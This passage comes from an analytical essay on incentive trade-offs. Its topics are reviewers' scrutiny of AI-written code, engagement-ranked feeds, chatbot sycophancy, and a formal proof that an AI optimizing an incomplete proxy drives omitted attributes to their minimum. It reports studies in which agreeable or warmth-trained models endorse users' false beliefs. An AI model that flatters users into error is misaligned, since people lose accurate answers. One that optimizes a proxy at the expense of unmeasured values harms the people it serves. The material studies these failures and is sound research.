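Reviewers might also comment less because they have come to trust AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers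 had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favor the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it with fewer comments could be reasonable, and adding reviewers might not restore the old level of scrutiny.

Trust in AI seems a less likely explanation for the decline in scrutiny at the company He and colleagues studied. They compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review, so the decline doesn't seem to have been specific to AI-written code.

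*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organizations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46 percent on the rest. Both rates could have fallen because reviewers divide limited time between the two groups, although some pull requests in the second group may contain AI-written code that left no trace.

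### From more code to more software

If a company instead insisted on careful human review of every change, its review standards would hold, but unreviewed changes would pile up and much of the extra code would never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

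Demirer and colleagues studied three types of AI tool: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. With all three, commits (the bundles of changes that developers save as they work) rose by 180 percent. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, while releases (the packaged versions of a program) rose by only an estimated 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. AI can supply some of that effort, but its contribution at each stage is min(a, φh), where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the human time spent reviewing it, and φ is the amount a person can review per unit of time. Once a exceeds φh, more AI output adds nothing until someone has time to review it.

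They then estimate how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next when human effort there stays fixed. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A, output at the next rises by a factor of

(0.75·A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Doubling output at one stage raises output at the next three stages by 43, 25 and 17 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 percent.

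The table shows the measured increases at each stage, along with what the formula gives for autocomplete.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured (%) | Autocomplete, formula (%) | Interactive agents, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | Starting point | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

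The formula fits well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match these autocomplete figures. They also infer the human bottleneck from the pattern, without observing how reviewers spent their time. Most of the decline comes before a pull request exists, when colleagues have nothing to review yet. Between pull requests and releases, the gain hardly changes with autocomplete but falls from 65 to 20 percent with interactive agents. A shortage of review could explain that drop.

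Other explanations fit too. AI agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count but not the number of releases. Developers may put more changes into each release, or the extra code may belong to projects that are not worth releasing. Some releases may come later, since the effect built up gradually.

Limited user attention could hold back software after its release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total ratings in the first three months after launch did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the added apps were worse or just harder to find. In Eastwood's report on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests moving people and resources to the later stages of development. If human time is the bottleneck, that shift should increase releases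 even without better AI.

### What the revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number at April 2026 levels of AI use, but all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. This is evidence against a surge of changes so faulty that someone had to undo them.

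However, a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. An update that breaks a payment page may be reverted within an hour, while duplicated code or an undiscovered security hole can remain for years. With fewer people reading the code, some faults might also take longer to find.

He and colleagues also measured bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request than in the week after merging any other pull request. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or new. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out harm to maintainability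 or an increase in defects.

### Direct measures of maintainability and security

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 written by people. Patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. No agent's code needed more follow-up changes per line than human code over the next 90 days. Differences between agents were larger. Developers reverted 6.1 percent of merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, 14.5 percent of those from Devin, and 11.5 percent of human ones. Claude Code's pull requests had the highest rate of suspicious patterns, 9.5 percent, but they were also about eight times as long as the others.

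These results are reassuring, but people may have given the agents easier tasks. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, before most of the growth at the company He and colleagues studied. Pattern matching misses flaws that depend on context.

A study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, found less favorable results. It used the same method as the company study and had some of the same researchers. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, the projects' speed increased only temporarily, while code complexity and warnings from automated checkers rose and stayed higher. Different units may explain part of the disagreement with Kraishan. A project that adds more code of the same quality per line will accumulate more warnings in total, and its maintainers have to deal with all of them.

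*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked problems introduced by about 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the study found a substantial share of these problems still present in the latest version of the code. It also cites tests by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which a newer model passed more benchmark tasks but produced more severe bugs.

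Most of this research judges maintainability by looking at the code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that researchers seldom measure the effort of maintaining it later. He and colleagues cite one controlled experiment in which other developers built on code written with AI help, and it found no penalty.

### Whether this is displacement

Careful human review seems to have been displaced at the company, since reviewers had limited time and each pull request got less of it as the number grew. But in the multitask model a stronger reward causes the harm, and here announcing the target had little effect by itself. The larger change was that writing code took less effort. An engineer's own effort had limited how much colleagues had to read, and dropping the target would not restore that limit. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the maintainers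 of Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, saw the same change among outside contributors, writing that AI agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions.

He and colleagues did not measure maintainability or security directly, so there is no known decline in either for displacement or neglect to explain. The target did not reward either attribute, but automated reviewers still checked most pull requests, and people commented on about a fifth.

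The trade-off could disappear if automated review were good enough. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can take over most reviewing and leave people to approve high-risk changes, unusual designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable. In Demirer and colleagues' model, this amounts to raising φ until human time no longer limits output. The company could test how close it is to that point by having people carefully review a random sample of pull requests after automated review and counting the serious faults they find. If they found almost none, the shadow price of reviewers' time would be close to zero, and the decline in human review would have done little harm to code quality.

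## A social media feed with a limited number of places

A company that runs short of careful review can hire reviewers or automate some of their work, but a limit in the output itself is harder to get around. A post in someone's feed affects how long they stay, how satisfied they are and how they feel about their political opponents. The platform chooses only the post, so it can't choose these effects separately. The post is an action channel, a single output through which a system affects several attributes at once. More compute can help the platform predict each effect, but it can't change the effects a given post has. The KL example had the same problem, because the padded answer was also the inaccurate one.

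### Ten posts and three places

Suppose a platform has ten posts to choose from and three places to fill.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

A platform that ranks by engagement shows A, B and C, which have a total engagement of 27 and a total satisfaction of 9. The most satisfying posts are D, F and G, with a total satisfaction of 27, so users lose 18 points of satisfaction. If each post's satisfaction equaled its engagement, A, B and C would be the best choice for both engagement and satisfaction, and users would lose nothing. They would also lose nothing if the feed had ten places, because every post would appear.

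| Places | Satisfaction when ranked by engagement | Highest possible satisfaction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| 7 | 42 | 49 | 7 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

If the feed had a fourth place, D would fill it and satisfaction would double from 9 to 18, even though satisfaction has no weight in the ranking. Wang and Huang's agent allocates nothing to an attribute that has no weight in its objective, but in a feed the level of such an attribute depends on which posts are chosen for their other attributes.

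Now suppose the platform cares about both attributes and ranks posts by satisfaction plus *a* times engagement.

| Weight on engagement (*a*) | Posts shown | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, F, G | 16 | 27 |
| 1.3 | A, D, G | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 27 | 9 |

This is displacement, and the scarce resource is a place in the feed. All four selections are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no attribute can rise unless another falls. The last step gains one point of engagement and loses five of satisfaction, so a platform at the last selection could weaken the incentive and lose little engagement.

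If the platform's objective contains only engagement, the platform shows A, B and C no matter how strong the reward is, and it neglects satisfaction. Adding satisfaction to the objective would end the neglect, but the platform would still have to give up some engagement to improve satisfaction.

Real rankings can disagree by about this much. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose which values their Twitter feeds should promote, such as caring or achievement. Across 188 feeds, the new ranking and the platform's own had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, so they ordered only about 53 percent of pairs of posts the same way. If engagement and satisfaction were unrelated in the example, the three most engaging posts would have a total satisfaction of 16.5 on average, compared with a best possible total of 27.

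### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. For each user, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

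The table gives the preregistered comparison with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
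| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, but satisfaction fell for political tweets, where the algorithm favored anger the most. The chronological feed is a weak baseline, since nobody selected its tweets to satisfy users.

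In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore improve satisfaction while reducing exposure to opposing views.

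A small change avoided much of this side effect. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and participants did not see more tweets from their own side. A platform can use ties this way to improve another attribute of the feed without lowering stated satisfaction.

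The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform has far more posts to choose from, so it might find civil ones from the other side. The audit also didn't measure how much engagement the third feed would lose, so it can't show how large the trade-off is.

Part of the problem may be which kinds of engagement the algorithm rewards. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express those people's own values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with theirs. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to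 posts that annoy them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies are the cause, which Epstein and colleagues have not tested experimentally, X could reduce the conflict by giving them less weight.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets. Field experiments can show what happens when people use a different feed for weeks or months.

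Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on well-being or on affective polarization (hostility toward the other party relative to one's own). The harm that the audit measured tweet by tweet may therefore not build up into a lasting change in how people feel about their opponents.

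*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people that kept the algorithmic feed but changed its order. For one group, the researchers moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91 percent. This group's feelings toward the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly, although a larger experiment might have detected a small loss. One reason may be that the hostile posts had not attracted more engagement than other political posts, so replacing them lost little engagement.

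In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

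Stray and colleagues conclude from the result for X that we can't assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. In the ten-post example, a feed that showed B, C and E would be off the frontier, because replacing E with D would improve both attributes. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and X may be optimizing for something other than minutes of use.

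Other attributes, including people's experience of the feed, depended on the same places. People reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of one that added news articles and another that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. A third ranking, which promoted constructive posts and pushed down toxic ones, reduced polarization by 0.042 without a significant decline in experience. Whether a platform must worsen people's experience to reduce polarization therefore seems to depend on which posts it uses to do so.

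### An answer to someone who is mistaken

The conflict is sharper when a chatbot gives a single answer, because that answer can't both endorse a user's false belief and correct it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Each version first answered general knowledge questions with no user opinion, then different questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher each rating was than the objective version's, after statistical adjustment.

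| Version | Correct, no pressure (%) | Correct, under pressure (%) | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3 | 59.6 | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6 | 44.7 | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6 | 8.7 | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions did about equally well when there was nobody to agree with, so the agreeable ones had not lost their knowledge. Under pressure, the baseline version was less accurate than the objective one but got higher approval. The strongly agreeable version was another 51 points less accurate than the baseline, with no significant gain in approval. If the same pattern held within one conversation, the strongly agreeable version would be well inside the Pareto frontier.

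Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't say whether anyone preferred a wrong answer. Their instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. An answer can correct a mistake warmly, so if tone explains the ratings, the two attributes conflict less than the table suggests.

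Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, nevertheless found that training five models to give warmer responses raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on consequential tasks such as medical advice. In the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated false beliefs, and 6.8 points higher on the unmodified questions, where there was no false belief to endorse. A conflict between warmth and accuracy within an answer can't explain the increase on unmodified questions, and the training may have overwritten some of what the models had learned.

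More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao with and without reasoning. All three were more likely to adopt a user's false belief with reasoning on if they had been uncertain before the user stated it. If they had first been correct, the effect of reasoning differed between models. Reasoning may help a model find the right answer, but the model still has to choose whether to give that answer or agree with the user.

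### When parts of an output depend on one another

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* formally models such conflicts. It describes an output by the amounts of its different characteristics, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The total can't exceed a budget, E, which represents compute. The amounts must also satisfy constraints that reflect what the model can produce, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃.

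For example, suppose a report needs one unit of background explanation for each unit of detail on either of its two subjects, and it already has 10 units of background. Until the two subjects have 10 units of detail between them, another unit on the second subject uses one unit of the budget. After that, it uses two, because the report also needs more background. More detail on the first subject can therefore raise the marginal cost of detail on the second from 1 to 2, which is effort-cost substitutability caused by the budget instead of the teacher's fatigue.

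Other constraints make characteristics complements. If x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂, the model can't produce x₃ without some x₁ or x₂, so more x₁ can lower the cost of x₃ from 2 to 1. A constraint that isn't binding doesn't affect costs at the margin, just as a cross-partial of zero wouldn't.

These constraints limit proportions rather than amounts. Doubling the budget lets the model double everything in its output but doesn't make any new mix possible. If every unit of useful content comes with a unit of error, a larger budget produces more of both.

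Combining several outputs can produce mixes that no single output could. Suppose x₃ counts correct references in a list, x₁ and x₂ count two types of false ones, and the constraint is again x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. One copy of the model produces (1, 0, 1) and another, with a different prompt, produces (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what the lists have in common gives (0, 0, 1), one correct reference and no false ones, which neither copy could produce alone. But this works only because the copies made different errors. If every copy has learned to agree with the user, comparing their answers won't remove the user's mistake.

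Combining outputs can also help when a prompt is too coarse to specify the right mix. Suppose a developer wants half a unit each of x₁ and x₂, but can reward only two features. Each unit of x₁ adds 1 to the first feature, each unit of x₂ adds 1 to the second, and each unit of x₃ adds 0.6 to both. A single model rewarded equally for both features will produce only x₃, because a unit of x₃ adds 0.6 to each feature and the desired mix adds only 0.5. The developer can get the desired mix by rewarding one copy for the first feature and another for the second, then averaging their outputs. Experiments with three GPT models on a toy task of listing references produced examples of both kinds of improvement.

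### Longer answers and separate systems

A longer answer removes a conflict between attributes when they need different content. For example, it has room to explain why a mistaken belief is appealing, correct it and suggest what to do next. Extra length doesn't let an answer both endorse the belief and correct it, because the correction withdraws the endorsement.

More places in a feed help only if people look at them. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts lower in the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling, and this changed how people felt. If users read three posts and stop, a feed of ten posts has the same conflict as a feed of three.

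A platform can also offer two feeds. In the ten-post example, one feed could show A, B and C while the other showed D, F and G, and someone who read both would lose nothing. In practice, people divide their time between feeds, and many stay with the default. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants, X offered an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76 percent of the participants were using the algorithmic one, which was the default.

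Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers, which suggests using separate AI systems for them. A developer could then reward one system strongly for a measured task without causing the other to neglect an unmeasured one. For instance, one system could write a program to pass a set of tests while another, trained without those test scores, wrote the documentation. This would address competition for tokens or model capacity, much as hiring a second teacher addresses fatigue.

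Using a separate system for each goal doesn't help if both systems have to share one channel. Suppose an engagement system fills two of the three places in the feed and a satisfaction system fills the third. They choose posts A, B and G, for an engagement of 23 and a satisfaction of 15. A single system that weighed both attributes could choose A, C and D, for an engagement of 25 and the same satisfaction. Neither specialist system chooses D, which does well on both attributes but isn't among the best posts on engagement and comes second on satisfaction.

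Schools can face the same problem. If two teachers share a class, an hour of drill still leaves an hour less for discussion, even if neither teacher is tired. Dividing the work between them protects discussion only if the timetable reserves time for it.

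## A recommender that optimizes two of four attributes

In the ten-post feed, users lost satisfaction because the platform ranked by engagement and had only three places to fill. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of conflict in a more general model, with a content recommender as its example. In the model, an AI system optimizes only some of the attributes people care about, for as long as it can. If all the attributes are subject to a common limit and the system reaches a stable state, those omitted from its objective end up at their lowest possible values. The model doesn't include fatigue, a charge for computation or a training penalty, so the limit has to come from the world the system acts on.

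The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this idea before it was proved. In an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), he warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables involved "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which can be very undesirable if people care about one of them. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes this remark as the intuition behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument. Russell did not specify when this happens, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives one set of conditions under which it does.

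### States, floors and proxies

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute people care about, and higher numbers are better. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. A state is feasible, meaning the world allows it, if every attribute is at or above its minimum and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C and U(s), the value people place on a state, are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Because C is strictly increasing, raising any one attribute while the others stay the same always uses up some of the available room.

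The designer gives the AI system (the "robot") a proxy P(s) that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. Attributes may be missing because the designer overlooked them, they are hard to measure, or including them would take too much engineering work.

The robot then moves the world from a starting state, s⁽⁰⁾, through a continuous path of feasible states, s⁽ᵗ⁾, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an optimization sequence. Their only other assumption about the path is that the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has no highest value.

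The recommender has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (whether people's interactions are meaningful), content diversity and community well-being. The value to people is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space in the interface. The same increase in an attribute therefore uses more of the 100 when the attribute is already higher. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the recommender to maximize revenue plus engagement quality.

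### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 concerns an optimization sequence that settles at some state s\*. At that state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

Suppose the recommender has finished optimizing and well-being is still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly doesn't change the proxy, which leaves well-being out, but it does lower C, which is strictly increasing in well-being. The recommender can then raise ad revenue slightly without violating the constraint. That raises the proxy, so the recommender can't have finished optimizing.

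In symbols, let k be an omitted attribute and j an attribute in the proxy, and write eₖ for a change of one unit in attribute k alone. Suppose s\*ₖ > bₖ. Choose ε > 0 small enough that s\*ₖ − ε is still at or above bₖ. Since C is strictly increasing in attribute k,

C(s\* − εeₖ) < C(s\*) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is strictly below zero and C is continuous, so there is some δ > 0 for which

C(s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0.

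The new state is feasible, and its proxy value is

P(s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) = P(s\* + δeⱼ) > P(s\*).

P(s\*) is therefore not the highest feasible value of the proxy. But because P is continuous, the proxy tends to P(s\*) along the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it approaches its highest feasible value.

The argument doesn't use U, so it can't show whether where the process ends is good or bad for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If people cared very little about diversity, the best state might also have diversity at its floor. The theorem describes only the end of the path, so it can't be used to tell how long the fall takes.

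### From 16 to 20 to 14.1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the recommender replaces a chronological or random feed that has high diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The squares already add up to the limit of 100, so the recommender can increase the proxy only by lowering diversity or well-being. In the table, revenue always equals engagement quality, and diversity always equals well-being.

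| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while total value rises and then falls. At the start, giving up a little diversity lets revenue rise by about seven times as much. At the best feasible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), the exchange is one for one. Once revenue and quality reach 7, each can rise by only another 0.07, which requires giving up a full unit of diversity and a full unit of well-being. A recommender that stopped at 99 percent of the highest proxy value would have left people no worse off than they started.

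Other routes would pass through different values, but they all end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the only state that maximizes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimizing any pair of the four attributes eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. With these starting values, each pair ends at a total of 14.1. A proxy with one attribute would end at 10, and one with three would end at 17.3, which is better than the starting 16 even though the fourth attribute falls to zero.

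The sum of squares in the constraint increases with an attribute only when the attribute isn't negative. Well-being of −5 would use 25 units of the budget, as much as well-being of +5, so a recommender that could push well-being below zero would have no reason to do so. The example therefore fits the model's assumption about C only if the floors are at zero or above. Even without floors, total value could never fall below −20 under this constraint, so a different constraint is needed to illustrate an unlimited loss.

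### How far total value can fall

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which people's losses have no limit. For every value u, the set of all states, including those below the floors, that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u to people must be compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction must therefore lead to states that are either impossible or worth less than u.

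Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of harm when floors are low. The guarantee applies to any value u, however bad, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits. If that attribute's floor is low enough, fully optimizing the proxy eventually reduces people's value to u or lower.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute, if the floor allows it, and so raise the proxy further. Full optimization therefore reaches proxy values that no state worth at least u can provide. Conversely, if the condition fails for some u, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a path on which the robot optimizes it fully while people's value keeps returning to at least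 u.

Two changes to the recommender's constraint illustrate both cases. In the first version, an attribute with value s still adds s² to C when s is 0.5 or more, but adds s − 0.25 when s is lower. This makes C strictly increasing for negative values too. In the second version, the four attributes must add up to 20 or less. The table shows where the recommender ends up as the floors for diversity and well-being get lower.

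| Floor | Proxy, curved constraint | Total value | Proxy, straight constraint | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 20 | 20 |
| −10 | 15.5 | −4.5 | 40 | 20 |
| −50 | 20.0 | −80.0 | 120 | 20 |
| −100 | 24.5 | −175.5 | 220 | 20 |

Theorem 1 holds in both versions, and the two omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, always end at their floors. With the straight constraint, each unit taken from well-being becomes a unit of revenue, so people lose nothing in total. With the curved constraint, revenue and quality become harder and harder to raise, so lowering the floors from −50 to −100 takes a combined 100 units from diversity and well-being but adds only 4.5 to the proxy.

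Proposition 1 describes this difference with a quantity called sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the value people gain from an attribute per unit of room it uses. The compactness condition holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends toward zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- A small increase in an attribute always uses room at no less than some fixed positive rate.

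The curved version meets all three. Sensitivity is 1 for values s up to 0.5 and 1/(2s) above that. When revenue is at 12.3 and well-being is at −100, people lose 1 and gain about 0.04 from moving a unit of room from well-being to revenue. In the straight version, every sensitivity is always 1, so none tends toward zero. Neither result shows that any real attribute has such a low floor, or that value can fall without limit.

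### A limit in place of a cost

Holmstrom and Milgrom used C for the teacher's cost, which the teacher weighs against the bonus. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, C limits which states of the world are possible, and the robot has no cost of its own because its objective contains only the proxy. The assumption that C is strictly increasing in every attribute takes the place of effort cost, because it means that lowering any omitted attribute lets the robot raise one that the proxy includes.

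A limit can make attributes compete even where a cost of the same form would not. The recommender's constraint is a sum of squares, one for each attribute, so its cross-partials are all zero. If a teacher's effort cost had zero cross-partials, rewarding one task would not displace effort from another. The recommender's attributes still compete because the sum is capped, as under Wang and Huang's compute budget.

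Like a compute cap, C does not make the overall size of the incentives matter, so the recommender would end in the same state if the designers divided the proxy by ten.

This example involves both displacement and neglect. The recommender shifts the budget that well-being was using to the two attributes it optimizes, but a larger budget wouldn't restore well-being, because the proxy gives it no weight. If the squares of the four attributes could add up to 200, the recommender would end at (10, 10, 0, 0).

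The recommender can take apart what was already there, whereas the worst Wang and Huang's agent can do is spend no compute on an attribute. In the Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes research on AI safety, Rohin Shah connects the model both to this point and to Russell's remark. Shah writes that an AI system with an incomplete objective will extract whatever resources were supporting an omitted attribute and use them elsewhere.

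In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer noticed how much depends on the form of C, writing that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could easily miss this. Either of two changes to the recommender's constraint makes Theorem 1 fail.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose first that well-being doesn't enter C, so only the squares of revenue, engagement quality and diversity have to add up to 100 or less. This assumption would suit an attribute that takes up no attention or screen space, such as how securely the platform stores passwords. The recommender still raises revenue and quality to 7.07 and lowers diversity to zero, but well-being can stay at 7.

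The proof now fails at its first inequality. Lowering well-being by ε leaves C unchanged, so it doesn't make room for more revenue. The recommender can reach the highest proxy value at every level of well-being, so it has no reason to prefer one level to another. This removes the incentive to push well-being to its minimum but doesn't protect it. A robot carrying boxes would be in the same position if two routes were equally short and only one had a vase in the way.

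The second counterexample puts well-being back into the budget and adds a rule that ad revenue can't exceed well-being, perhaps because unhappy users leave. The highest proxy value is then 12.2, which the recommender reaches at (4.08, 8.16, 0, 4.08). Diversity still falls to zero. Well-being stops at 4.08, so if it had started at 1, the recommender would have had to raise it.

With this rule, C is the larger of two quantities: the sum of squares minus 100, and revenue minus well-being. The second falls as well-being rises, so C is no longer strictly increasing. At the final state, lowering well-being would leave revenue above what the rule allows, so the robot can't take the first step of the proof, even though well-being is well above its floor.

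The rule protects well-being without anyone measuring it, but only to the extent that revenue depends on well-being. In the best state, well-being would be 5. Total value ends at 16.3, compared with 16 at the start and 14.1 without the rule.

A real attribute might follow the theorem, either counterexample, or a mixture that changes as the system optimizes. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of X's algorithm on well-being. This result is consistent with both counterexamples, but also with a conflict too small or too slow for a seven-week experiment to detect.

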